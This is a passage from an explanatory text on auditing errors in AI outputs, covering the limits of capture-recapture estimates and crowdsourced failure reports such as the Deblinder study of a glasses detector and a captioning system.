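Capture-recapture undercounts errors if both reviewers follow the same profile, because it assumes that an error the first reviewer finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Suppose that both check only the 200 in-profile claims in the larger example and that each recognises 80% of the errors there. Each finds 24 of the 30, and about 19 are the same, so the formula gives a total of 30. That total omits the ten errors outside the profile, which neither reviewer could have found.

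Even if both reviewers check everything, the estimate can be too low when the same errors are hard for both of them. Suppose that 20 errors are easy and 20 are hard, and that each reviewer recognises 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each finds 24 errors, 18 of which the other also finds, and the formula gives a total of 32 instead of 40. Two business analysts who know no chemistry would have this problem with errors in chemistry.

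If the reviewers instead divide the work, with one mostly checking figures and the other mostly checking legal claims, they will find few errors in common and the estimate will be too high. The method works best when the reviewers check the same claims but have different knowledge and don't see each other's notes. It then estimates how many errors both missed in those claims. The company still needs random audits to estimate errors in unchecked claims.

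### Searching for errors nobody expects

Random audits can estimate how often rare errors occur but seldom find many of them, so companies can also ask people to look for errors. An early method, Beat the Machine, asked people to find examples that an AI system would get wrong. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the first study to show that people could do this effectively. In a test on hate speech, participants quickly found websites that the system misclassified. But Beat the Machine didn't group the errors into patterns, which a reviewer needs to know what to check in the next report.

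Cabrera and colleagues collected "failure reports", users' short descriptions of how or why a system went wrong. They paid online workers to write 163 reports about a program that detects glasses in photographs and 55 about a program that writes captions for pictures. The glasses detector was over 99% accurate, so its failures would have been hard to find by random checking.

Their software, Deblinder, picks out common phrases from the reports and places those with similar meanings near each other on a map. In the reports about glasses, "thin", "transparent" and "rims" appeared close together, which suggested that the program had trouble with thin or clear frames. In the reports about captions, the map pointed to captions that mentioned a frisbee when the dog in the picture was just standing there. Ten people who had built AI systems tried Deblinder and found consistent patterns of failure.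 Training a model on more examples of these patterns improved its performance.

A cluster of reports doesn't prove a pattern, because users describe only the failures. Clear frames might be common, and the program might fail on them no more often than on dark ones. Users can also be wrong about the cause. The people with clear frames might all have worn their glasses low on the nose, for example. Deblinder therefore lets developers test a suspected pattern by running the program on new pictures of people with clear frames, or by darkening the frames in a picture to see whether the answer changes.

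The workers in this study saw only pictures that the researchers already knew the program had got wrong, so the results show that people can describe errors usefully, but not that users would notice them in ordinary work. Cabrera and colleagues also found that the approach suits only tasks where users understand the material and see the system's output directly. Readers of the battery report might notice a wrong company name, but few would notice an error in the chemistry.

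Users' reports don't depend on where reviewers look, so they can reveal errors in slices that nobody checks. Nobody knows how likely a user is to notice and report a particular error, so reviewers can't weight these errors or add them to an estimate of the total. But reviewers can use them to find new slices to check. If a customer complains that the battery report confused kilowatts with kilowatt-hours, the company could check 50 randomly chosen statements about power or energy from its recent reports. If eight are wrong, that slice belongs in the profile.
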